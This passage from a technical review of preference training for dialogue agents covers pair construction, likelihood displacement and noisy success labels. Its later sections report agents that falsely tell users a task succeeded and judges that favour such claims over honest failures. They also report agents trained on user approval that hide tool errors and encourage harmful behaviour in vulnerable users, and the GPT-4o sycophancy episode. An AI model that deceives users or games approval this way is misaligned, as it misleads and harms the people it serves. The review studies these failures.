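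½ + ½ × |p₊ − p₋|

If the strong model uses bold headings in 80 percent of its replies and the weak one in 30 percent, the winner can be identified from headings alone 75 percent of the time. Adding more prompts does not change this figure. An average over all prompts can hide a difference within one kind of task, such as a notation that only one of the models uses in mathematics. If the pairs come from a varied pool of models, the same model sometimes writes the winner and sometimes the loser, so these differences partly cancel. A difference in length does not cancel if better models generally write longer answers.

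To test this, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset with answers from many models and labels from a language-model judge. They kept the prompts but had fixed pairs of models write new answers, always labeling the larger model's answer as the better one. Training on the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points for the small model those data were designed for, while training on the new data lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

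The models may have learned less from the fixed couples because length and formatting made the winners easy to identify. *Reward accuracy* is the share of training pairs in which the winner's log-ratio, divided here by the reply's length, exceeds the loser's. It differed by about 27 percent between the two kinds of data and was higher for the fixed couples, so the models were better at telling winners from losers in the data from which they learned less. In the pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, the winner was longer 82 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent in the original data. Two couples from the OLMo 2 family showed no such bias in length, but formatting still distinguished winners from losers. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting features such as bold type ranked a winner above a loser 83 percent of the time for one OLMo 2 couple and every time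 for another couple.

This is good evidence that shortcuts existed but weaker evidence that they caused the poor results, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the features and retrain. They also assume that the real difference in quality is the same in both datasets. The answers were new, so some of the higher reward accuracy could come from clearer differences in quality. But clearer differences should have improved the models, and the models did not improve.

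The original dataset also differed in that it used a judge, so a further experiment left the judge out. It used nine models in three tiers of ability and drew the winner from a higher tier than the loser. Three of the four trained models had better average results than with fixed couples. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain over the untrained model rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. All four stayed well below the result with the original data, so variety alone solves only part of the problem.

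Geng and colleagues' findings still stand for the models and prompts they used, and nobody has established why the same recipe failed here. The failure is consistent with ACT's comparison on a small dataset, where pairing a strong Gemini model with a weak one did worse than SFT. For dialogue agents, this is a reason to use both successful and unsuccessful conversations from each model, or to sample both from the agent itself.

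### How large the difference should be

A wide gap in quality between the two conversations makes the label more reliable, but the pair then usually differs in other ways too. Pan and colleagues separated the effect of the gap from the effect of the winner's quality. They scored answers with a reward model, built datasets with chosen levels of both, and measured the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to single requests. Better winners raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant, while a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the winners were identical.

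They also prove that the loser can become almost irrelevant when the winners are fixed and the losers are random samples from the model in training. The average gradient of the log-probability over a model's own samples is zero, so when β is small and every pair has nearly the same weight, the losers' contributions cancel. Training is then close to SFT on the winners, and in experiments the two methods gave similar results. The proof does not cover losers chosen because they were judged failures. An agent's failures are not a random sample of its behaviour, so lowering their probability still has an effect on average. Methods such as ETO, which pair expert successes with the agent's own failures, depend on choosing losers this way.

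Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models. They found, by contrast, that results improved as the quality gap between winner and loser grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Using winners better than the model being trained added little. Two datasets made the model worse, and both used the 72-billion-parameter model as the winner and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model as the loser.

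The two groups may disagree because they used different tests. Their starting point cannot explain it, since both trained the same 8-billion-parameter model. Pan and colleagues found their large effects on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge sees the style of the whole answer, but on a set of mathematics problems, better winners raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.8 points. Geng and colleagues averaged eleven benchmarks, most of which check for a correct answer. Both groups found that the winner should not be much worse than the model in training, and that widening the gap eventually stops helping.

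Neither study measures how much of the gap is relevant. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a ratio for this purpose:

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

The number r is the difference between the two replies' scores from a reward model. The denominator measures how much the replies differ overall, where e is the number of token edits that turn one reply into the other and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores well if one reply is clearly better and the two are otherwise similar.

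Huang and Goyal compared three ways of building pairs. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Both replies from the model itself, reward model picks the winner | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Replies from Gemma and Mistral, reward model picks the winner | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Same replies, Gemma always wins | 13.3 | 10.3 |

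The pairs in which Gemma always won had the lowest DCRM. The winning replies in those pairs tended to contain more emojis, and so did the trained models' answers. Across datasets, improvement correlated more strongly with DCRM (0.59) than with the reward difference alone (0.43). Choosing the pairs with the highest DCRM from an existing pool of Gemma and Mistral replies raised Llama 3.2's win rate from 20.0 to 24.5. Similarity alone was not enough. When the researchers ignored the reward and chose the most similar replies, Llama 2's win rate reached only 14.8.

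A correlation of 0.59 leaves much of the variation unexplained, and a reward model that favours long answers would treat length as a relevant difference. All these experiments used single replies. They still support building pairs that branch from the same point in a conversation, because the shared history removes many irrelevant differences. Whole dialogues would be harder to score this way because the edit count would include every difference in what the user said.

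### Task difficulty and the length of a dialogue

A difference can also mislead when it comes from the task rather than the agent. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that when agents repair software, their failed runs are longer than their successful ones. A developer might conclude that agents should learn to finish sooner. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) re-examined this finding in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 software bugs.

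For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent. But hard bugs take more steps and also cause more failures, so Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same bug, using the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others did not. In this comparison, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps to the failed runs' 39.6, and they were longer on 63 percent of the bugs.

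A small invented example shows how both results can be true. The successes are longer within each row but much shorter overall.

| Bugs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8, averaging 22 steps | 2, averaging 20 steps |
| Hard | 2, averaging 62 steps | 8, averaging 60 steps |
| All | 10, averaging 30 steps | 10, averaging 52 steps |

Easy requests tend to produce short, successful conversations, so pairing a success on one task with a failure on another would teach an agent to stop early. If both conversations in a pair answer the same request, its difficulty is the same for both and cancels out of the margin. KTO labels each conversation separately, so an agent trained with it could still learn to imitate the short conversations that easy requests produce.

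The reversed result does not show that longer runs are better, either. On any one bug, the successes and failures came from different agents, and stronger agents may take more steps. A developer who trains one agent on its own runs needs to know whether that agent's longer runs on the same task succeed more often. The data cannot show this because each agent tried each bug only once.

The same caution applies to the habits that Mehtiyev and Assunção recommend. Agents that read more code before their first edit fixed more bugs, and so did agents that spent more of their steps on testing. The comparison is among 19 agents, so a capable language model could cause both the habit and the success. One agent fixed 78 percent of the bugs with almost no testing.

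An agent's response to a mistake may be more informative than the length of its run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by command-line agents in *Failure as a Process*. Of the successful runs, 71 percent contained at least one error. Signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74 and 72 percent), but the agent responded to at least one of them in 92 percent of the successes and only 37 percent of the failures. Part of this gap is inevitable, since a run with a serious error can succeed only if the agent corrects it. The gap still suggests a better pair than two complete runs, because training on complete runs would also reinforce the successful run's mistakes. A developer could restore the agent to the moment after an error message and pair a continuation that deals with the error with one that ignores it.

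## When training lowers the good reply as well

Training on a pair can make the agent worse even when the pair has the right label and its replies differ in the right respect. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it falls whenever the bad reply's probability drops by a larger factor than the good reply's, even if both drop. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this drop in the good reply's probability during contrastive training, while the loss is falling, *likelihood displacement*.

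The table sets out the earlier example, in which two results of training on the liabilities pair have the same loss (β is 0.1).

| | Before training | Both replies end at 0.4 | Both replies end at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of asking | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability of guessing | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a vague answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Log-ratio of the question | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
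| Log-ratio of the guess | 0 | −0.405 | −1.792 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| Success rate | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

In the last column, the vague answer gains everything the other two lose.

Displacement does no harm if the replies that gain probability are as good as the one that loses it. If "Which year are you asking about?" loses probability to "Do you mean 2018 or 2019?", the user is served equally well. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse replies.

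### Why similar replies fall together

Displacement can happen on this pair because all replies in a neural network depend on the same weights, so a training step that lowers the score of the guess can also lower that of the question. If each reply had its own adjustable score, the step would always raise the question's score and lower the guess's.

Let g⁺ be the gradient of the good reply's log-probability and g⁻ that of the bad one's. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, which changes the good reply's log-probability in proportion to

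g⁺ · g⁺ − g⁺ · g⁻

The dot product g⁺ · g⁻ measures how much the two gradients overlap. If it exceeds g⁺ · g⁺, the good reply falls.

Suppose the model has two weights, one that raises the probability of any reply about a specific year and one that raises the probability of questions. Suppose also that g⁺ is (2, 1) for the clarifying question and g⁻ is (3, 0) for the guess. The step is g⁺ − g⁻ = (−1, 1). It changes the question's log-probability by −2 + 1 = −1 unit and the guess's by −3 units, so the gap grows by 2 units although both replies become less likely. If the question, the guess and the vague answer start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the vague answer's log-probability has to rise by 10 units to keep the total probability at 1.

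Razin and colleagues turned this idea into a score that a developer can compute before training. A language model represents the text at each token position as a vector, called a hidden embedding. If H⁺ is the sum of these vectors over the good reply and H⁻ the sum over the bad one, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the good reply's probability. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each hidden embedding directly, so the researchers tested the prediction. They ranked the pairs in a standard preference dataset by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the good replies fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two replies in a pair did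 not predict how far the good reply's probability fell.

In pairs with high scores, the bad reply was often longer than the good one. The hidden embeddings of different replies nearly always have a positive dot product, so every extra token in the bad reply tends to raise the score. This could explain why SDPO's agent collapsed when the losing segments were longer than the winning ones, although nobody has tested this.

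### One prompt, one word

Researchers had attributed displacement to small models, long replies or interference between many training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt in each run, with one-token replies. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the better reply's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

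| Model | Better reply | Worse reply | Probability of the better reply | Replies that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" and another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yes", "yeah" and other spellings of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
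| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "no", "never" and other spellings of "sure" |

The probability lost by the better reply went to harmless variants of it when the two replies had opposite meanings, but much of it went to the opposite answer when their meanings were similar. A model stores a vector for each token it can produce, and training it to prefer "No" to "Never" favours tokens whose vectors point in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction cancels much of what the two words have in common, presumably including their negative meaning, so the remaining direction can favour "Yes".

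### The refusal experiment

The same thing happened with full replies. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between two replies of the same kind. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70 percent of the pairs contained two refusals.

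After DPO, Llama 3 8B refused 33.4 percent of the training requests, down from 74.4 percent, and Gemma 2B refused 54.8 percent, down from 80.5 percent. The drops on held-out requests were similar. No training pair labeled a harmful reply as better than a refusal. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

A dialogue agent could lose a habit in the same way. If it already asks for the missing year most of the time, many pairs will compare two clarifying questions, and training on them could make it guess more often. This is an inference from results on single replies, and Razin and colleagues note that displacement is often benign when models learn to follow general instructions.

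### The loss permits it, similarity causes it

*Rethinking DPO* attributes the fall in the good reply's probability to the rejected reply. Halving the probability of the guess from 0.10 to 0.05 widens the gap as much as doubling that of the question from 0.2 to 0.4, because the gap depends only on ratios. The paper concludes that the rejected reply dominates the loss, and that driving its probability to zero minimises the loss whatever happens to the good reply. This is true of the loss as a function of the two probabilities, but training changes the network's weights, and the DPO gradient multiplies the gradients of both log-probabilities by the same factor. The shape of the loss therefore explains why displacement is possible, and the overlap between the replies helps explain why it affects only some pairs.

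*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy can make both replies in a training pair less likely. DPO's derivation starts from a penalty for moving any reply's probability away from the reference model, but the same loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the replies in the training pairs. Under that narrower penalty, if some reply outside the pair has at least as high a reward, the best policy lowers both replies in the pair to at most 1/e, or about 37 percent, of their original probability. The proof describes ideal solutions and does not predict what a given training run will do.

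Pipano and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B for four passes over a set of paired summaries. Of the good summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63 percent kept losing it in every later pass. The model's win rate against its untrained version was 51.8 percent after one pass, 45.0 after two and 34.7 after four. Overfitting could explain part of this decline.

The fall can be very large if training continues long enough. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which a small model, GPT-2 Medium, was trained on the same 100 pairs 1,000 times. The average log-probability of the good replies fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while the average for the bad replies fell from −258.9 to −436.9. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that process images, where the good reply's log-ratio under DPO rose at first and declined markedly after step 1,000.

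### Pairs that share a history

The previous sections favoured pairs that branch from the same point in a conversation, because the shared history removes many irrelevant differences. But the shared history could also make displacement worse. The model computes the hidden embeddings of both replies from the same history, so the embeddings are likely to be more alike than those of turns from two conversations that diverged many turns earlier.

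How similar the two replies are also depends on what the agent does at the branching point. In the refusal experiment, both replies in each pair answered the same request, but pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower similarity scores than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. "Which year are you asking about?" and "909 dollars" are different actions, so they may be a fairly safe pair even with an identical history. Two wordings of the same question are riskier. A developer can keep the shared history and require the two actions to differ.

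Several studies of multi-turn training report displacement or something that looks like it. Tajwar and colleagues saw it increase when they used several pairs per task, but their pairs were whole dialogues. Tang used pairs that branch from a shared history. In the settings that improved the customer-service agent, the good action's log-ratio stayed above zero during training. Where the log-ratio turned negative, the agent lost earlier skills, even though the margins were wider. Since Tang varied only the training settings, the shared history cannot explain the difference.

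Other evidence is less direct. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes a tool-using agent, trained on pairs of efficient and inefficient paths, whose accuracy and reward dropped sharply after step 150. The paper's explanation is that both paths in each pair contained tool calls, so penalising the inefficient one gradually suppressed tool use altogether. Horst and colleagues suspected displacement in Playpen but did not establish it. A plot in *SDPO* shows only the difference between the probabilities of good and bad segments, which can grow whether the probability of the good segments rises or falls.

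Displacement therefore occurs in multi-turn training, but it is only a plausible inference that it affects branching pairs more. Testing this would require comparing pairs from the same conversations that share different amounts of history, and recording the probability of the good reply itself.

### Changing the loss

Several remedies change the loss so that it depends on more than the gap. The table applies them to the two results for the liabilities pair. A useful remedy should give the bad result a higher loss than the good one, and preferably higher than the loss before training.

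| Loss | Before training | Both replies end at 0.4 | Both replies end at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| DPO plus SFT on the winner, weight 1 | 2.303 | 1.556 | 2.942 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.650 | 0.701 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.649 | 0.683 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.641 | 0.644 |

**An added SFT term** directly raises the probability of the good reply. Chen and Yuille (2026) tested its effect on tool-using agents in *Agentic-DPO*. At each turn of an expert's path, the agent proposes four actions. Software discards any that are equivalent to the expert's action, and the most probable of the rest becomes the loser, so both actions in the pair follow the same history. On a set of tool-use tasks, removing the SFT term lowered a 2-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 90.9 to 72.5 percent and a 4-billion-parameter agent's from 76.5 to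 62.5 percent. SFT alone, with the same augmented data, reached 83.4 and 72.4 percent, so the contrast helped only in combination with the SFT term. Chen and Yuille attribute the effect to preventing displacement, though the term also keeps the agent's output in a valid format.

The SFT weight is hard to choose. *Rethinking DPO* points out that with β at 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT term pushes the good reply up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does. Only the DPO term fades as the margin grows, so training drifts toward plain imitation. In an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, combining the two terms pushed the probability of the good replies toward 1 and moved the model far from its reference. Yuan and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best result on single requests at 0.03. Chen and Yuille used 0.5, and Tajwar and colleagues used 1.

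**Bounded DPO**, the method that *Rethinking DPO* proposes, limits how much the loss can gain from lowering the bad reply. It replaces π(y⁻ | x) in the margin with a mixture:

λ × π(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ) × π₀(y⁻ | x)

With λ at 0.5, the mixture for the guess can never fall below half of 0.6, or 0.3, however rare the guess becomes. Once the mixture is close to 0.3, the loss can fall much further only if the good reply becomes more likely. For a single pair, the paper proves that the good reply keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability if the loss falls at every step. The good reply's probability could still halve when λ is 0.5, and the proof does not cover many pairs that share one network.

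On a test of following precise instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 after bounded DPO, 73.5 after DPO with an SFT term and 72.7 after plain DPO. A 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.2, 26.0 and 25.3, in the same order. Each score comes from a single run, the differences are small, and none of the tasks was a dialogue.

**DPO-Shift** reduces the weight of the bad reply by multiplying its log-ratio by a number f below 1. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prove that one training step then leaves the good reply more probable than a DPO step would, whenever the gradients of the two replies overlap positively on average. For Llama 3 8B, 71.4 percent of the test pairs had such an overlap. The margin is usually smaller than with DPO, so the model separates good replies from bad ones less reliably. In the liabilities example, even f = 0.5 gives the bad result a lower loss than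 no training.

With f at 0.95, the average probability per token of good replies in the test set was about 1 in 4.5, compared with 1 in 19 after DPO. But higher probabilities did not always mean better answers. On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers from 1 to 10, Llama scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.74 with f at 0.9, 6.44 at 0.95 and 6.12 at 0.5. Setting f to 1.05, which gives the bad reply extra weight, soon made the model produce unreadable text.

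Pipano and colleagues propose another reweighting, SquaredPO, which divides β by the ratio of a reply's current probability to its old one. If the good reply's probability halves, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back toward the reference model. Good replies still lost probability on average, but only 4.21 percent of those that fell in the first pass kept falling, compared with 99.63 percent under DPO. After four passes, the win rate was 51.0 percent, compared with 34.7 percent for DPO. The two methods did about equally well after one pass, so the benefit appears mainly in longer training.

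The formula doesn't rule out displacement, however, because the bad reply's β also grows when that reply's probability falls. For the liabilities pair, SquaredPO gives the bad result a lower loss (0.331) than the good one (0.647). Its advantage in practice may come from pairs needing smaller changes in probability to reach a low loss, at which point they lose influence.

### Changing the data

Filtering removes the pairs that cause the problem and leaves the loss unchanged. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. An SFT term on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less. Computing the scores takes only one pass of the model over the data. The drawback is that most of the data must be discarded, since the benefit disappeared when the researchers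 kept much more than 15 percent of the pairs. Tang had only 161 pairs, so keeping 5 percent would have left about eight.

Comparing the wording takes less computation. Tang aligned two paths message by message and used software to drop any pair whose actions were more than 80 percent similar as text. This removes near-duplicates, but Razin and colleagues' results suggest it will miss pairs that use different words and have similar internal representations. It could also discard useful pairs, such as two tool calls that differ only in the year. Comparing what the actions do, as Chen and Yuille's software does, avoids that mistake.

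Fresh on-policy data can correct displacement after it has happened. Suppose training has left the liabilities agent answering vaguely 80 percent of the time. In its next hundred conversations, 72 of the 78 failures will open with a vague answer, so training on new pairs built from them will make vague answers less likely. Training on a fixed dataset that contains only questions and guesses would never have this effect.

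But on-policy data don't prevent displacement within a round. The harmful refusal pairs were on-policy, and two replies sampled from the same model are often similar. Generating new conversations also makes training slower. For a 9-billion-parameter agent on τ-bench's retail tasks, Chen and Yuille measured time per training step relative to SFT. GRPO, which generated new conversations for every step, took 13.6 times as long and reached a success rate of 40.0 percent. Agentic-DPO took 1.6 times as long and reached 41.4 percent. It regenerates only the agent's single wrong actions, at points along the expert's path, so it cannot correct mistakes in situations the expert never encountered.

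## When the wrong dialogue is called a success

A wrong verdict on a dialogue's outcome can reverse the labels in a contrastive pair, so that training makes the worse dialogue more probable. The damage depends on how often the verdicts are wrong, but even more on whether the errors favour one kind of behaviour.

### Random and systematic error

Even with correct verdicts, a lucky guess beats the clarifying question in one usable liabilities pair in ten.

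Now suppose that verdicts are also wrong at random one time in ten. A reply whose true chance of success is Q then appears to succeed with probability

0.9 × Q + 0.1 × (1 − Q)

This gives 0.82 for the question and 0.50 for the guess, so the guess now wins 18 percent of the usable pairs. Training still pushes the agent toward the question, but establishing the difference between the two replies with the same confidence takes about 1.8 times as many conversations. The better reply still scores higher as long as the error rates are the same for every reply and the rates of false success and false failure add up to less than 1.

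An error in the success label is systematic when its rate depends on what the agent did. Suppose the user judges whether the dialogue succeeded, cannot see the table, and is satisfied with any figure. Every guess then counts as a success. Asking a question still counts as a failure when the user gives up before getting an answer. If these users account for half of the failures after a question, asking appears to succeed 95 percent of the time, when the true rate is 90 percent.

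| Verdict | Apparent success of the question | Apparent success of the guess | Usable pairs won by the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0.90 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Wrong at random one time in ten | 0.82 | 0.50 | 82% |
| User accepts any figure | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0% |

An agent trained on the pairs in the last row learns to guess, so its true success rate is 0.5 instead of 0.9. The ranking of the two replies reverses once users accept more than about 89 percent of the wrong figures.

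More data reduces only the random error. If the developer runs five continuations from each reply and compares the number of successes, random error reverses 8 percent of pairs instead of 18 percent. When users accept any figure, the guess is still preferred in every usable pair, and the share of comparisons that produce a usable pair rises from 5 to 23 percent, so the agent learns the mistake faster.

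### Programs that check the result

A confident tone doesn't affect a program that compares the final database with the correct one. Its errors come mostly from what it doesn't check. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined conversations that τ-bench had counted as successes, with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as the agents. GPT-5 also served as the judge, using the company's policy and the reference solution to check for six kinds of violation, such as breaking a rule, inventing a price or claiming an action the agent had not taken.

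Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes contained at least one violation, depending on the agent and the type of task. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68 against 61 percent), but a lower one when only successes without violations counted (16 against 27 percent). The researchers read all 131 airline conversations that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94 percent of them. The judge therefore raised few false alarms there, but this check does not show how many violations it missed.

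A single misquoted rule disqualifies a conversation just as an unauthorised refund does, so these figures don't show that most customers got the wrong result. But even a minor violation matters when training on whole dialogues, because the loss reinforces every agent turn in the dialogue labelled successful.

A few verdicts were wrong because the simulated user ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action. The agent had no chance to carry out the action, and the task counted as a success by accident. In other tasks, the program penalised a legitimate solution that the task definition had left out.

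Research on coding agents has measured how often poor work produces a correct result. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,136 runs in which an agent's software repair passed the tests. For each of 47 tasks, they merged successful runs into a map of known routes to a solution, leaving out the run they were scoring. A run scored poorly if, for example, the agent retried failed edits blindly, skipped verification or worked in a confused order. They classed 10.7 percent of the passing runs as lucky and 20.2 percent as ideal. The share of lucky runs ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 percent across eight models.

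The exact percentage depends on the cutoff the researchers chose, and a sound but unusual solution can score poorly because few other runs resemble it. Still, several public collections of training runs are filtered only by whether the tests passed, so they include the lucky runs. A model trained only on successes learns to imitate the blind retries that happened to work. Contrastive training may do better if blind retries usually fail, because they will also appear in many of the losing runs. Sahoo and colleagues leave training on the scored runs to later studies, so nobody has yet measured how much the lucky runs harm a model trained on these data.

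### Model judges

Many conversations have no database to check them against, so developers ask a language model to judge whether they succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested such judges on tau2-bench, where a program determines the true outcome. Advani looked for *false successes*, in which the agent tells the customer that it has completed the task although the database shows otherwise. Among 1,730 failed conversations by eight models, false successes made up 45 percent of failures in airline, nearly half in retail, and only 3 percent in telecom, where the user can also check and change things. The telecom figure is based on 15 cases, and telecom differs from the other two domains in other ways too.

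Five models judged a sample of 295 conversations. Each was measured by the probability that it gave a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 with the full task specification, so missing task information was not the main problem.

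The judges' errors were also systematic. Advani compared false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admits that it could not complete the task. Every judge tended to rate the honest agent lower, in 70 to 82 percent of comparisons depending on the judge and its instructions. If a developer used such a judge to rank two of these failed conversations, one of each kind, the judge would usually prefer the false claim, and training would teach the agent to claim success.

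Cao and colleagues' judge seems far more reliable than Advani's judges, but it had a different task. It had the policy and the reference solution and searched for specific violations, while Advani's judges gave one verdict on the whole conversation. The two studies also measured different things, and a judge can be right about most of the conversations it flags but still miss many others. None of Advani's judges is among the strongest current models, so newer ones may do better.

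A simple word-frequency classifier trained on labelled conversations scored 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of conversations, it found 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.69 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Using it as a training reward would also be risky, because the agent could learn to change its wording without changing what it does. A program that checks the database avoids this problem wherever a database exists.

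### How much a cleaner label is worth

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, measured both how often the labels were wrong and how those errors affected the trained agent. The method relabels failed dialogues as successes by changing the request. For example, an agent asked to find a supplier below a certain price might compare seven suppliers and find one just above the limit. It failed, but the same work would satisfy a user who only wanted the comparison. One language model writes the new request, and a second has to agree that the dialogue fulfils it.

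Human annotators then checked a sample of the accepted labels. The table shows the share they rated invalid and the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter agent on web tasks it had not seen in training.

| Check on the new requests | Invalid labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| One model used twice | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| One model | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No minimum confidence | 15.0% | 22.3% |
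| No relabelled failures, successes only | – | 17.8% |

The fall from 5.9 to 2.9 percent could be chance, since the sample sizes imply a change from 10 invalid labels in 169 to 4 in 137. The confidence filter made a clearer difference. Even with 15 percent invalid labels, the agent did better than one trained only on the original successes, so the extra data was a net benefit despite the errors.

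Ding expresses this trade-off as a lower bound on the expected gain:

p × gain with perfect labels − (1 − p) × harm from a wrong label

where p is the share of valid labels. With p at 0.971, the bound stays positive unless a wrong label does more than about 33 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At 0.941, the limit is about 16. The bound treats every wrong label alike, so it cannot show whether the wrong labels all teach the same bad habit.

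Without DPO training on contrasting pairs, the agent's success rate fell from 26.5 to 24.0 percent. However, each pair contains the same dialogue path under two different requests, with the new request as the winner and the original as the loser. The two sides have different contexts, so the constant β log Z(x) need not cancel. The tasks were web searches and tool use, so the noise rates do not carry over directly to conversations with users.

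### Approval in place of success

Users can rate every conversation without an expert or database, but they can judge only what they see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used several rounds of KTO, which learns from single conversations labelled good or bad.

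In one setting, a user asked the agent to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the agent mentioned the error, and within a few rounds the agent learned not to mention it. Instead, it falsely reported that the booking had succeeded, ignored the error and asked for more details, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea. The original model, which had safety training, had almost never behaved this way. Similar problems appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

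In a second setting, simulated users described a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions suggested that they were easily influenced. When only 2 percent of users were like this, the agent learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

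Such a small group can have this effect because its ratings all push the agent's replies to that group in the same direction. Suppose 2 percent of users approve only of harmful encouragement and the rest approve only of sound advice. An agent that gives everyone sound advice earns approval from 98 percent of users, while one that gives harmful encouragement only to the 2 percent earns approval from everyone. The average rises by only 2 points. Because the group is so small, average scores can also hide the change. After training with 2 percent of such users, the agent scored the same as before on standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

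No real users took part, and some of the simulated reactions were deliberately extreme. The experiment shows what behavior training on approval can produce, but not how often that behavior occurs in deployed products. The booking result depends on a weaker assumption, because real customers often cannot see whether a tool call worked.

A milder form of the problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two roles for user ratings.

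The first was in training. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing reinforcement learning signals, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies, but OpenAI did not establish that they caused the whole problem.

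Ratings also affected the decision to release the model. In a trial with a small share of users, thumbs ratings and other results suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. Since training and the trial both relied partly on users' approval, a model that had learned to please users could do well in both.

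### What the user says next

A user's next message contains more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. "I meant 2018" shows that the reply missed the request and also supplies the missing fact. But corrections drawn from such messages are noisy, which is why the rewrites by Jin, Xu and colleagues brought little gain without quality filters.

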